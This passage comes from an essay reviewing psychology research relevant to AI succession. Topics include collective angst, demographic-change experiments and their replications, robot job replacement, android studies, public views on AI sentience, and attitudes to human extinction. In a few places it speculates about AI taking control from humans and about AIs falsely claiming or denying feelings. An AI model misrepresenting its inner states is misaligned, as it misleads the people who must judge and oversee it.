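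The other three studies looked at what people want to do when they feel this angst. French Canadians who felt more angst about English Canada had a stronger desire to strengthen their own group. Jewish participants also had a stronger desire to do this if they reported thinking more about the Holocaust or if the researchers reminded them of it. Only the effect of the reminder was tested in an experiment. The French Canadian result is a correlation, and people who already care deeply about their group might both worry more and want to do more for it.

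A group can also seem to be disappearing when it becomes more like its neighbours. In *One day we might be no more*, Wohl, Giguère and colleagues (2011) found that people who identified strongly with their group felt collective angst at the prospect of it losing its distinctiveness, and wanted to act to protect it. The three samples had only 42, 60 and 94 people, which is weak evidence for an effect that depends on how strongly each person identifies with the group. If the effect holds up, it is relevant to uploading and to AIs that write and talk like people, since both blur the line between humans and machines.

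*Will We Be Harmed, Will It Be Severe, Can We Protect Ourselves* found that Québécois felt collective angst when they thought a threat was likely to harm their group, expected the harm to be severe, and doubted that the group could protect itself. A severe threat should therefore cause less angst if it seems preventable.

This worry does not always make people hostile. *Extinction Threat and Reciprocal Threat Reduction* reports two experiments that varied what Israelis read about their country's ability to cope with a nuclear-capable Iran. The threat made participants less willing to compromise with Hamas in one experiment but more willing to compromise with the Palestinian Authority in the other. Frightened people may seek a compromise if they think they can negotiate with the other side.

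### Experiments on demographic change

The best-known experiments on fear of replacement test how white people react to forecasts that they will become a minority. People often confuse these forecasts with the "great replacement", a false conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with non-white immigrants. Migration and birth rates are changing the make-up of many Western countries, but there is no such plot, and people's reactions to the forecasts are not evidence of one. Stefaniak and Wohl note that the manifesto attributed to the gunman who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, in 2019 gave the theory as his main motive.

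Craig and Richeson (2014), in *On the Precipice of a "Majority-Minority" America*, first used data from an old opinion survey of 369 white Americans who belonged to neither main party. The survey asked some of them whether they had heard that white people were no longer a majority in California, and asked the others about the number of Hispanic people. The odds of leaning Republican were 1.65 times as high in the first group as in the second. The two versions of the survey differed in other ways too, so Craig and Richeson ran a better-controlled test.

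Craig and Richeson gave 415 white Americans from a nationally representative sample one of two press releases. One described the Census Bureau's projection that racial minorities would together outnumber white people by 2042, and the other described Americans moving around the country more. Those who read the projection agreed more strongly that gains in minorities' status would reduce the status of white people, averaging 5.23 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.77 for the others. They also took more conservative positions, even on defence spending and health care. The effect on policy views was small, explaining about 4% of the variation that remained after accounting for age, gender and education. In a companion paper, Craig and Richeson reported that the same kind of information increased racial bias.

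In their last two experiments, with 170 and 188 people recruited online, some participants read the projection with an extra paragraph saying that the relative status of racial groups would probably stay the same, and that white Americans would still have higher average incomes and wealth. These participants did not show the conservative shift. The population forecast was identical, so people seem to have objected to losing status rather than to the population change itself.

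In a follow-up, *Information about the US racial demographic shift triggers concerns about anti-White discrimination*, the reassuring paragraph again removed the political shift, but white participants still expected more discrimination against themselves in future. People can believe that their group will keep its high status and still worry about how a new majority will treat them.

Stefaniak and Wohl measured collective angst directly in three countries. White participants read about either the coming demographic change or their country's current population. The table shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

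| Sample | Collective angst | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **77 Canadian students** | 0.82 | 0.41 (not significant) | −0.27 (not significant) |
| **302 Americans** | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| **555 Britons** | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Angst rose in every sample, but in the American one it rose only among people with at least moderately zero-sum beliefs, who thought gains for minorities had to come at white people's expense. Americans with low scores for these beliefs felt no more angst after reading the article than the control group did. The evidence is weaker because Stefaniak and Wohl recruited fewer than the 250 Canadians they had hoped for, and the Britons who read about the change already held slightly stronger zero-sum beliefs than the control group. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a demographic forecast threatens people who assume that the other group's gain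 is their loss.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

The claim that these forecasts make people more conservative has not held up well. Craig and Richeson published a correction to their paper in 2015 (*Corrigendum*). In a working paper, *Information about Whites Becoming the Demographic Minority Does Not Influence Political or Racial Conservatism*, McCarthy reanalysed the national sample and found only a borderline effect on policy views (p = 0.054) and no overall effect on attitudes to minorities.

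McCarthy then repeated the national experiment with the same materials and 891 white Americans. Perceived status threat rose by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale, but policy views and feelings about minorities didn't change. If anything, people who read the projection were a little more positive about the country's future. Three more experiments used other versions, including a blunt warning that white people would lose power and a television news clip, and none made people more conservative.

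A larger test in July 2024 had similar results. The 2,100 white Americans who took part read either an unrelated article or one about their group's shrinking share of the population, of voters, or of actors and audiences. All three articles on decline strengthened readers' belief that white people were losing status, by about 0.3 standard deviations. But symbolic threat didn't rise, realistic threat barely did, and neither policy views nor feelings about racial groups changed. The one notable exception was the article about voters, which made readers slightly more willing to take political action against minorities, such as putting up a yard sign for a candidate who had insulted immigrants.

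One explanation, which McCarthy favours, is that most white Americans had already heard about the projections by the 2020s and may have made up their minds. Another problem is that the original question asked whether minorities' gains would reduce white people's status, and someone can agree with that and still think it's fair. *Shifting Demographics, Shifting Perceptions* found that in a nationally representative sample of 1,600 Americans, most Republicans, Democrats and independents considered the demographic shift neutral or good.

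People readily notice that their group is losing its place, but whether they mind varies widely. There is better evidence for collective angst than for a political shift, though the three experiments in the table come from one team and nobody measured angst the same way in the later tests.

Policy may affect how much people mind growing diversity. *Integration policies shape ethnic-racial majorities’ threat reactions to increasing diversity* tested whether people feel less threatened where the rules for integrating immigrants are more inclusive. It used three experiments, with 469, 733 and 1,745 white Americans, and ten years of survey data from almost half a million people in 30 European countries. It concludes that policies shape the reaction even when diversity rises suddenly or people hear they will soon be a minority. This is more encouraging than Craig and Richeson's reassurance, which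 worked by promising white people that they would keep their advantages.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The demographic experiments are closest to sidelining, because the majority shrinks but doesn't disappear. The match is still poor, because White Americans who become a minority will remain citizens with a vote, and they can marry and have children with their new neighbours. The studies of extinction threat are closer to conquest and dwindling, but the Jewish participants were remembering an attempt to exterminate their people. People have no such memory of a threat to all of humanity, so they have to rely on films and arguments to imagine one.

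AIs are also not yet a group in the way that nations are. Social identity theory is about people who see themselves as members of a group. Thousands of copies of a chatbot may be running at once, but it's far from clear that they have interests of their own, let alone shared ones. The idea of realistic threat should still apply to AI with little trouble, because people can fear losing their income or their say in government to a mere tool. The Luddites smashed machines that threatened their living without supposing that the machines were a rival people.

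AI is less clearly a symbolic threat. Such a threat usually comes from another group whose values might displace ours, and an AI that only makes paper clips has no religion or customs to spread. An AI could still make people feel that humans are no longer special, which is closer to the worry about distinctiveness. And since threat depends on perception, thinking of AIs as "them" may be enough to make people feel threatened. Experiments with robots and AI are needed to test whether people do think of them that way, because studies of Québec alone can't show it.

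Another difference is that humans build AIs, whereas no one decides on a country's birth rate. The research on Québécois suggests that this should matter, because people feel less collective angst when they think their group can protect itself. Humanity could stop building more powerful AI, but one person can't, and someone who thinks nobody else will stop it either won't be much reassured that humans are in charge. I expect collective angst about AI to depend heavily on whether people think anyone will stop it, which surveys could test.

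Because people make AI, some of the hostility toward it may be aimed at other people. When Musk and Page quarreled in Napa, Page's attitude alarmed Musk. Someone who says she doesn't want AI to replace us may mainly distrust the companies building it, or fear that a rival country will build it first. The out-group is then human, and the older research applies to her almost unchanged, but it explains her feelings about those companies or that country, not about machines.

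Humanity as a whole has also rarely faced an out-group. The last Neanderthals died about 40,000 years ago, and no record survives of what people thought of them. Most of us rarely think of ourselves as human in contrast to anything else, yet the worry about lost distinctiveness appeared in people who identified strongly with their group. A powerful AI might make people identify more strongly as human and unite against it. It might equally push them to side with their own country's AI against another country's. The Israeli experiments show that the same threat can make people more willing to compromise with one adversary and less willing with another, so the idea that humanity would unite against AI is conjecture.

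The finding about zero-sum beliefs is more likely to apply to AI. It doesn't depend on anything peculiar to race, and people who think that every gain for AI is a loss for humans are likely to worry more than people who expect both to gain. Reassuring people about their rank, by telling them that humans will stay in charge, would probably calm them too, but only because it tells them that the replacement won't happen. It wouldn't help someone who accepts that AI will take over and wants to know how it will treat her. Changing who people count as "us" would be a different kind of remedy.

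The comparison can also mislead by making fear of AI look as baseless as the "great replacement" theory. That theory is false because the plot it describes doesn't exist, which was clear without experiments on white people's feelings. Whether AI could take control from humans or kill them is a separate question that has to be answered with evidence about AI. Israelis felt collective angst about a nuclear-armed Iran, and Britons who read about a census felt the same emotion, but this similarity isn't evidence about whether Iran could build a bomb.

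## How people react when machines take human roles

Psychologists have tested some of these ideas directly with machines, by showing people robots or asking them to imagine losing a job to one. In these experiments a machine takes over a job, or a role such as doctor or son-in-law, but doesn't replace humanity as a whole. They are the closest research has come to recording how people feel when faced with a replacement.

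### Losing a job to a machine or to a person

Most people would rather see someone else's job go to another person than to a robot, but this preference tends to reverse when the job is their own. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) reports this reversal in 11 scenario studies and surveys of about 2,000 people in Europe and North America. In a typical scenario, a firm that has to cut costs can replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Some participants imagined watching this happen, and others imagined being one of the employees. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of the observers wanted the replacements to be human, compared with 40% of those who imagined losing their own jobs. Participants' ratings of how sad, angry or frustrated they would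 feel followed the same pattern.

Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal through social comparison. People judge their abilities partly by comparing themselves with others, and they do this less with machines. If a firm gives your job to someone else, it seems to have decided that they are better than you. Losing the job to a robot hurts less, just as being slower than a calculator isn't embarrassing. Participants' ratings fit this explanation, since they rated replacement by robots as less of a threat to their self-worth than replacement by people.

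Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports that participants also felt less threatened when their replacement was a person who relied on AI or other technology to do the job. That person is still human, so the effect can't come only from losing to a machine. It seems to depend on whether the replacement's success reflects badly on the person who has to leave.

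The same people expected robots to do more harm to their economic future. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes this worry and the threat to self-worth as opposing feelings, with the threat to self-worth being stronger. Observers have no pride at stake, so they have less reason to prefer the robot. The reversal also appeared among people who had recently become unemployed, so it is less likely to be a product of imagined scenarios. But the participants were choosing between two ways of losing a job, so their preference for the robot doesn't show that they would welcome it.

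If social comparison is the right explanation, the robot's advantage should shrink as machines become easier to compare ourselves with. A translator may not mind when a program looks up words faster than she does, but she could mind if her clients start praising its style. Wang, Kim and Kim (2023) studied how robots' human qualities affect job insecurity, and explained the link mainly through social comparison. In a summary of their work, the University of Hong Kong advises managers to make robots less humanlike and to teach employees how robots differ from people.

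### Robots that look too human

Machines that look like people might blur the line between humans and machines. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) tested this in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* with photographs of three kinds of robot. Mechanical robots, such as a snakelike one, looked nothing like people. Humanoids had a head and limbs but were plainly machines. Androids were built as copies of a human body.

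In the first study, each of 182 Italian participants saw one kind of robot and rated how much they agreed with statements about several kinds of damage it might do, such as lessening the value of human existence or soon controlling humans. In the second study, 51 psychology students saw all three kinds of robot and also rated how much each blurred the boundary between humans and machines. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

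| Type of robot | Damage to humans, first study | Damage to humans, second study | Blurring the boundary, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanical** | 2.19 | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| **Humanoid** | 2.62 | 3.08 | 2.72 |
| **Android** | 3.23 | 4.16 | 4.47 |

Androids worried people most in both studies. In the first, the robots' human appearance statistically explained the difference, but participants' beliefs about whether the robots had minds did not. In the second, the sense that androids blur the boundary between humans and machines explained part of the difference. Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors, who claim to belong to a group without meeting its conditions and tend to be treated harshly by its real members. Three later studies, using pictures of the same three kinds of robot, again found a link between human appearance, blurred boundaries and perceived damage.

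The worry was mild, though. In the first study, participants on average disagreed that robots would do damage, even when the robots were androids. The average for androids rose just above the midpoint in the second study, where people saw all the robots side by side and 49 of the 51 participants were women. Women had also been more worried than men in the first study. The damage scale also doesn't separate different fears, so someone who fears that criminals will misuse androids can get the same score as someone who fears for human identity.

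Photographs may also make androids seem creepier than they are in person. Ferrari and colleagues cite a case in which 24 people met an android called Geminoid HI-1, and 45 of their 70 comments included something positive. Yogeeswaran et al. point to earlier findings that people vandalise humanlike robots less, and treat them less harshly, than machinelike ones. So resemblance to humans seems to have more than one effect, and a robot can be pleasant to deal with while its existence still bothers people.

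Ferrari and colleagues suggest visibly marking androids, such as with a tattoo or special clothing, so that nobody mistakes them for people. They doubt this would be enough, since an android with a tattoo would still mix human and mechanical features.

### Redefining what makes us human

People can also protect the distinction between humans and machines by changing which traits they consider essential to being human. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) first identified which of 20 traits people think AI shares with us, such as using logic or language, and which they consider distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs. Then they gave about 800 people an article to read. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, half read about an "artificial intelligence revolution" and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated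 distinctively human traits, including personality, morality and relationships, as more essential to being human than the other group did.

Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect and report it from five studies with 5,111 participants in total. It fits an older observation by the roboticist Frédéric Kaplan, cited by Ferrari and colleagues, that chess stopped seeming typically human once machines could play it. Reading about what AI can do may simply have made participants think harder about how people differ from it, so the effect doesn't necessarily mean they were frightened.

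This habit of redefinition is a problem for anyone who hopes people will accept an AI successor as part of humanity. If people define being human by whatever machines still can't do, then when a machine acquires a new human trait, they may just decide that the trait was never essential. They might eventually run out of traits. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people will get used to AI's advances or keep finding new ways to set themselves apart.

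In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the developmental psychologist pilyoung describes research in which exposure to ChatGPT led participants to question whether the human mind was unique in what it can do and in its capacity to feel. Feelings are an obvious way to distinguish humans from a machine that can reason, and Santoro and Monin's readers fell back on such traits. This research suggests that using a fluent chatbot can make people less sure that those traits are uniquely human.

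### Machines that people can't control

A robot may also seem threatening because it acts on its own. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, studied how a robot's perceived autonomy affects people's acceptance of it. They concluded that autonomous robots threaten both human identity and practical interests such as safety and resources, which are the symbolic and realistic threats described in the previous section. Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, also link aversion to autonomous technology to concerns about control and human uniqueness.

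*As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes recent experiments in China by Liying Xu, Feng Yu and colleagues. The researchers started from the idea that people who lose control of their lives look for structure elsewhere. They had 270 participants read either an article about robots taking human jobs or one that dismissed the idea as a fad. Those who read about job losses felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control had a stronger preference for strict social hierarchies.

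That link was only a correlation, so Xu and colleagues next varied people's sense of control. They asked half of 400 participants to write about a time they had been firmly in control, and the other half to describe an ordinary routine. The threatening article increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who described a routine.

In the last experiment, 458 people watched videos of robots either doing tasks competently or struggling with them. They also read an essay about a society that was either well prepared to govern AI or in disarray. Watching competent robots made people favour hierarchy only if they had read about the society in disarray. This resembles the earlier finding that Québécois felt less angst about a threat when they thought their group could protect itself. It also suggests that people's alarm at a machine depends partly on their view of the government in charge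 of it.

Yu cautions that participants may not have distinguished robots from AI, and that Chinese people are relatively accepting of unequal hierarchies. The result might differ in a country like Denmark. If it holds, though, the result is troubling, because people who respond to robots by wanting clearer ranks will presumably want to put somebody at the bottom.

### Whether robots unite people or divide them

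Social psychologists have long known that people can become friendlier towards an out-group when they see both groups as part of a larger one. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, propose that robots could have this effect on all of us. Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, but both are flesh and blood, unlike robots. They call the resulting sense of closeness to all humans "panhumanism" and tested the idea in six studies of people recruited online.

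| Study | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **1** (181 people) | Rated how anxious robots and various human out-groups made them | People more anxious about robots were less prejudiced, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25 |
| **2** (323 people) | Read that robots were taking jobs, or that the threat was a fad | Slightly less prejudice on two of three measures after reading about job losses |
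| **3** (599 people) | Rated out-group members as doctors, politicians or partners for their children; half also rated robots | Those who also rated robots scored out-group members 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| **4** (729 people) | Shared out bonuses in an imaginary community, with or without robot workers | White participants gave minority workers $4.37 less than white ones without robots, and $1.50 less with them |
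| **5** (583 people) | Wrote about robots, breakfast or a time they had felt anxious | Writing about robots made people identify with one more group out of twelve, but prejudice did not fall overall |
| **6** (607 people) | Read that robots might soon marry people and run for office, or read neutral instructions | People felt closer to humanity and scored out-group members 5.2 points higher |

Jackson and colleagues pooled the studies and estimated a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the sixth study, the effect was similar among white, Black and Hispanic Americans, so it doesn't come only from white people becoming more generous.

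Some of the individual studies have problems. In the third, participants may have looked more favorably on a foreign son-in-law or a surgeon of another religion only because the alternative was a robot. They could prefer the human without feeling united with humanity. The text in the sixth study told participants to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became common, which comes close to telling them what answer the researchers hoped for.

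The bonus game is better evidence, because the participants who saw robots did not have to think about unity. But its main result only narrowly passes the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.04), and the discrimination it measured was modest, a few dollars of make-believe money. VICE's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism* objects that fighting racism isn't that simple. Jackson and colleagues never claimed it was, and they report evidence against their own hypothesis. Across 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also saw larger increases in open prejudice, partly because of rising unemployment.

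Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*. Drawing on 12 studies with 31,581 participants, they found that people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes to immigrants. Seven of the studies used American and European data from 1986 to 2017. Gaskell, summarising the research on his blog, notes that the link held across political ideologies and after allowing for worries about other threats to jobs, such as offshoring.

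The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes two ways automation could increase opposition to immigration. It makes jobs scarcer, so immigrants look more like competitors (a realistic threat). It also changes the value of work, which unsettles people who prize hard work and self-reliance and makes them more protective of their culture (a symbolic threat). Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found that both kinds of threat helped explain the link between worries about automation and support for restricting immigration.

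Esade's *The invisible shift* reports that in their final experiment, on layoff decisions, people who imagined a robot replacing them were more likely to decide that immigrant workers should lose their jobs first. The article attributes this to a zero-sum mindset, which was also associated with greater angst among white Americans who read demographic forecasts.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

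Part of the conflict may come from how the researchers analyzed their surveys. Some people give high ratings to every worry on a list, which alone makes fear of automation correlate with fear of immigrants. Jackson and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating before some of their main analyses. But this creates another bias, because anyone who rates robots above their own average has to rate something else below it. Raw ratings therefore tend to produce a positive link, and adjusted ratings a negative one. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's correlations are still more convincing, since they come from far more people and hold after controlling for other worries about jobs. But we can't tell from them which worry comes first, or whether something else, such as a dislike of change, causes both.

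The experimental results are harder to dismiss, and the role robots play in each scenario probably matters. Jackson and colleagues suggest that robots bring people together when people see them as a distinct group, like humanoids on a factory floor. Self-checkout machines are more likely to look like an economic change that leaves humans competing for what remains. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* describes the divisive kind of automation as a gradual loss of jobs with no obvious culprit, because firms stop replacing people who leave.

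This is plausible, but scarcity may matter even more. In the bonus game, everyone had a job and a basic salary that covered their needs, so robots could make people feel united without requiring them to give up much. Rating a stranger as a possible son-in-law also required no sacrifice. In the layoff experiment, someone had to lose their job. The same robot might make workers see an immigrant colleague as a fellow human when their jobs are safe, but as a rival when only one of them can stay. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to vary both whether the machines look like a group and whether there are enough jobs for everyone.

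Jackson and colleagues also suggest that workers may blame foreigners because they don't know that machines are taking the jobs, but telling them apparently doesn't help. The political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation was a much greater risk to jobs than immigration or trade. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people's views on immigration and trade did not change in any of her three studies. Her results are a problem for both sides, because thinking about automation did not make people noticeably kinder or harsher to immigrants.

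Newer machines could weaken the unifying effect. Jackson and colleagues relied on robots being so different from people that the differences between people seem small. *AI induced dehumanization* deals with humanlike machines, which make that contrast less clear. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* explains the underlying theory that people may mentally group an AI with humans when it seems to have emotions. They still think it has less of a mind than a person does, so including it lowers their view of humans in general. If this is right, a sympathetic chatbot could make a stranger seem slightly less human, even though a metal robot could have the opposite effect.

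### Workers are not heirs

None of these experiments asked people who should inherit the world, and a worker's reaction to losing her job to a robot is weak evidence of how she would feel about humanity being sidelined or dwindling away. After a layoff, she can still vote, raise children and demand a share of the income the robot generates. She would lose her say in how robots are used if humans were sidelined, and if humanity dwindled away, there would eventually be nobody left to compensate.

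It is unclear which half of Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni's result would apply to AI successors, because everyone alive is both an observer and someone who will eventually be replaced. As observers, people might want the newcomers to be human, just as they did for other people's jobs. As the ones being replaced, they might find it less humiliating to lose to a machine, since few of us expect to outdo a computer. But that comfort depends on not comparing ourselves with machines, and the studies of human-looking robots and of essential traits suggest that people do compare humanity with them. Someone who doesn't mind losing to a computer at chess could still hate the idea of computers outclassing humanity.

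The machines in these studies also lacked most of what might make a successor seem like one of us. No robot had grown up in a family, and none treated human history as its own past. Ferrari and colleagues found that beliefs about a robot's mind did not explain why androids worried people, but their participants hardly believed that androids had minds. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated androids' capacity for experiences such as pain and joy at 2.39 on average. We can therefore infer little from this result about how people would treat an android they thought was conscious, and even less about one that had also sat with a dying relative.

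The android photographs are also old, dating from 2013 or earlier, and most of the job experiments came before people could ask a chatbot for advice. A better test would tell participants that humanity will die out peacefully, then vary what comes next: biological descendants, machines that remember us, or machines that don't. It should also include an empty planet, because some people may object to the end of humans rather than to the machines that follow.

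## How much people care about artificial minds and about human extinction

Anyone who compares a future of conscious machines with a future of humans has to decide how much the machines' lives matter and how much human survival matters. Researchers have asked the public about both, but rarely in the same question.

### Minds that can feel

People give moral concern mostly to beings they think can feel. Psychologists call seeing a mind in another being "mind perception", and they usually divide it into agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel things like hunger or joy). Nobody feels sorry for a chess program when it loses, because it seems to have some agency but no experience. People will risk their lives for a newborn baby, which seems able to feel but can barely plan or act. A successor far cleverer than any human could therefore get very little sympathy,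 because cleverness counts as agency.

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has tracked public views of artificial minds since 2021 through its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report on 3,500 responses from one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2021, Americans saw more mind in AI and cared more about its welfare than the team had predicted, and both measures had risen by 2023.

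The newest wave with published results took place in November and December 2024, although *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another in 2025. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two groups of American adults from the 2024 wave. One matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The other came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

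| | Census-matched sample (1,099 people) | Prolific sample (1,510 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Think sentient AIs already exist** | 17% (another 38% unsure) | 11% (another 25% unsure) |
| **Think sentient AIs are possible** | 35% (another 40% unsure) | 41% (another 34% unsure) |
| **Support a ban on developing sentient AI** | 66% | 57% |
| **Have had a conversation with a robot or AI** | 29% | 64% |

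Support for a ban was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. It seems to be rising slowly, though Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about the trends. It's hard to know what supporters are worried about, since some may want to protect humans and others the AIs. YouGov's *How much responsibility do we have to treat human-like AI well?* explains that the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang opposes creating sentient machines because he thinks we would make them suffer enormously. YouGov's poll suggests that many people share his low expectations. Among Britons, 53% thought humans would have a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat a human-like AI well, but only 15% expected people to do it, and 50% expected them to treat it badly.

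The census-matched Americans expressed more moral concern for AI than the Prolific group did, and they also saw more risk in it. These views are compatible, since someone can want an AI treated kindly and also kept well away from power.

The gap between the samples is a problem for other research on machines, because psychologists often recruit people online, as Jackson and colleagues did for their studies of robots and prejudice. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers couldn't correct for it by reweighting their data. An online sample may understate both how much the public cares about AI and how much the public fears it.

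General questions about "robots/AIs" also lump together very different things. A person might pity a companion robot that begs not to be switched off and feel nothing for a program that sets insurance premiums. Pauketat criticises social scientists for treating AI as a single thing, and mentions a project by Ladak and colleagues that mapped how people see the minds and moral standing of 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities. A successor would be one kind of AI, so the average attitude to all of them is weak evidence of how people would receive it.

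### When artificial minds might exist

Concern for machines would be misplaced if none of them ever felt anything. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise how likely "digital minds" are, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They counted only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will create one. For one existing by a given date, the medians were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

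Some people who believed that artificial minds could have experiences relied on a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Suppose a surgeon swaps the parts of your brain for electronic ones, a few at a time, and each new part does exactly what the old one did. You would go on thinking and talking as before. If experience needed living tissue, yours would have to fade or vanish while your thinking stayed the same, which seems hard to believe. Sceptics replied that doing the right computations may not be enough for experience, and that a mind might need a biological body.

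These estimates are probably too high. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that they recruited largely through networks of people who already take digital minds seriously. The differences between groups are another reason for doubt. The digital minds researchers and the AI researchers put the chance of a digital mind by 2040 at about 50%, while the philosophers and other academics put it at 35%. The seven professional forecasters, who have the most practice with such questions, put it at 15%.

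The public also has no settled view of when AI might become sentient. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a larger survey, found that AI researchers and members of the American public both saw an even chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. But Americans in AIMS expected sentient AI within about five years. The wording may explain much of the difference, since AIMS respondents guessed a number of years, while those in the other survey estimated how likely such systems were by particular dates. A result that may shift by twenty years or so with the wording shouldn't carry much weight.

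Whether digital minds arrive before or after artificial general intelligence could matter more for succession than the dates when they arrive. In Caviola and Saad's survey, 89% of the experts thought digital minds were unlikely to come before artificial general intelligence, which they defined as AI that matches or beats humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. If they're right, AIs will be able to take over most human work before any of them can feel anything. People might then be asked to accept AI successors before there are any digital minds to care about.

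The experts also forecast how people would react if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. They expected a substantial part of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years of its creation, but to badly underestimate how much those minds could suffer or flourish. There might be moderate support for basic protection from harm, but few people would support full civil rights. The resulting harm could be very large, because the median expert expected digital minds to have the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

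An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* suggests that people's attitudes would depend heavily on safeguards. Respondents imagined working at a tech company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, then rated their support or opposition on a scale from −2 to 2. Members of the public who read nothing about safeguards were almost exactly neutral, averaging 0.04. The average was 0.25 among those who read that there were some safeguards and −0.70 among those who read that there were none, so reading that there were none lowered support more than reading that there were some raised it. AI researchers were somewhat more supportive than the public overall.

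### Learned barriers and missing cues

People rank animals below humans, so they may do the same with machines. Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. In *The moral standing of animals* (2019), Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber treated it as a psychological attitude that researchers can measure, much as they measure prejudice between human groups. Measuring speciesism does not settle whether it is wrong.

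Matti Wilks and colleagues found in 2021 that children favour humans over animals less than adults do. This suggests that people learn at least part of the preference as they grow up, perhaps from what they are fed and which deaths make adults cry. But the preference could also strengthen with age without being taught, as an interest in romance does, or children may just be very fond of animals.

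It's even less certain that the result would carry over to machines. Today's children are growing up with AIs that tell them stories and help with their homework, so they may find it easier to care about artificial minds than their parents do. But they may equally learn to see AIs as products to be thrown away and replaced. If people do learn which beings matter, the next generation could learn either to include machines or to exclude them.

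People would find it especially hard to sympathise with a highly alien mind, because they recognise suffering from cues such as a face, a cry or a flinch. A mind spread across several data centres, with no body or voice, might be capable of more misery than any human, yet outsiders might see only a slight rise in power use. To get any sympathy, it would have to borrow human cues, by speaking in a trembling voice or putting on a face. But the android studies found that human-looking machines can make people feel that something distinctively human is under threat.

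The signs of feeling that an AI learns from people are also poor evidence that it feels anything. An AI that has read millions of accounts of grief can describe grief movingly whether or not it feels any. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected only a minority of unconscious AIs to claim to have experiences, and a minority of conscious ones to deny having them. But with billions of systems running, even a small minority would be many misleading machines. An alien mind would therefore get no concern if it kept quiet, and if it pleaded for concern, people could see it as a rival and also suspect it of faking.

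The AIMS results suggest that people can see AI as a risk and still care about artificial minds. But sympathy for an artificial mind wouldn't be enough to make anyone want it to inherit the Earth. People would also have to accept the end of human control, and perhaps of humanity.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States how bad it would be if humans died out. In their first study, 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. Participants felt strongly that it needs to be prevented (an average of 6.01 on a seven-point scale) and thought that reducing the risk should get somewhat higher funding priority than areas like education and health care.

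More surprisingly, 22% didn't call it bad. Some of them may have been thinking of the harm humans do to other species, or of how much suffering there is in human life, but that's a guess.

When Schubert and colleagues asked the same people whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45, barely above the midpoint of the scale. Some arguments for succession depend on the enormous number of happy artificial minds that could one day exist. These arguments are unlikely to persuade someone who sees little gain in adding one more happy human.

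The main experiments used a comparison devised by Parfit, and much like the one Tegmark makes between killing 90% and 100% of humans. Participants ranked three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone.

Most people ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80% of people dying as worse, and everyone dying as the worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked them which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% dead and everyone dead. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, but only the second includes the loss of humanity's future. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the second difference was greater. Parfit thought it was, and expected most people to disagree.

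Other participants saw altered versions of the question. One was about zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. In the last, humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression unless everyone died. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

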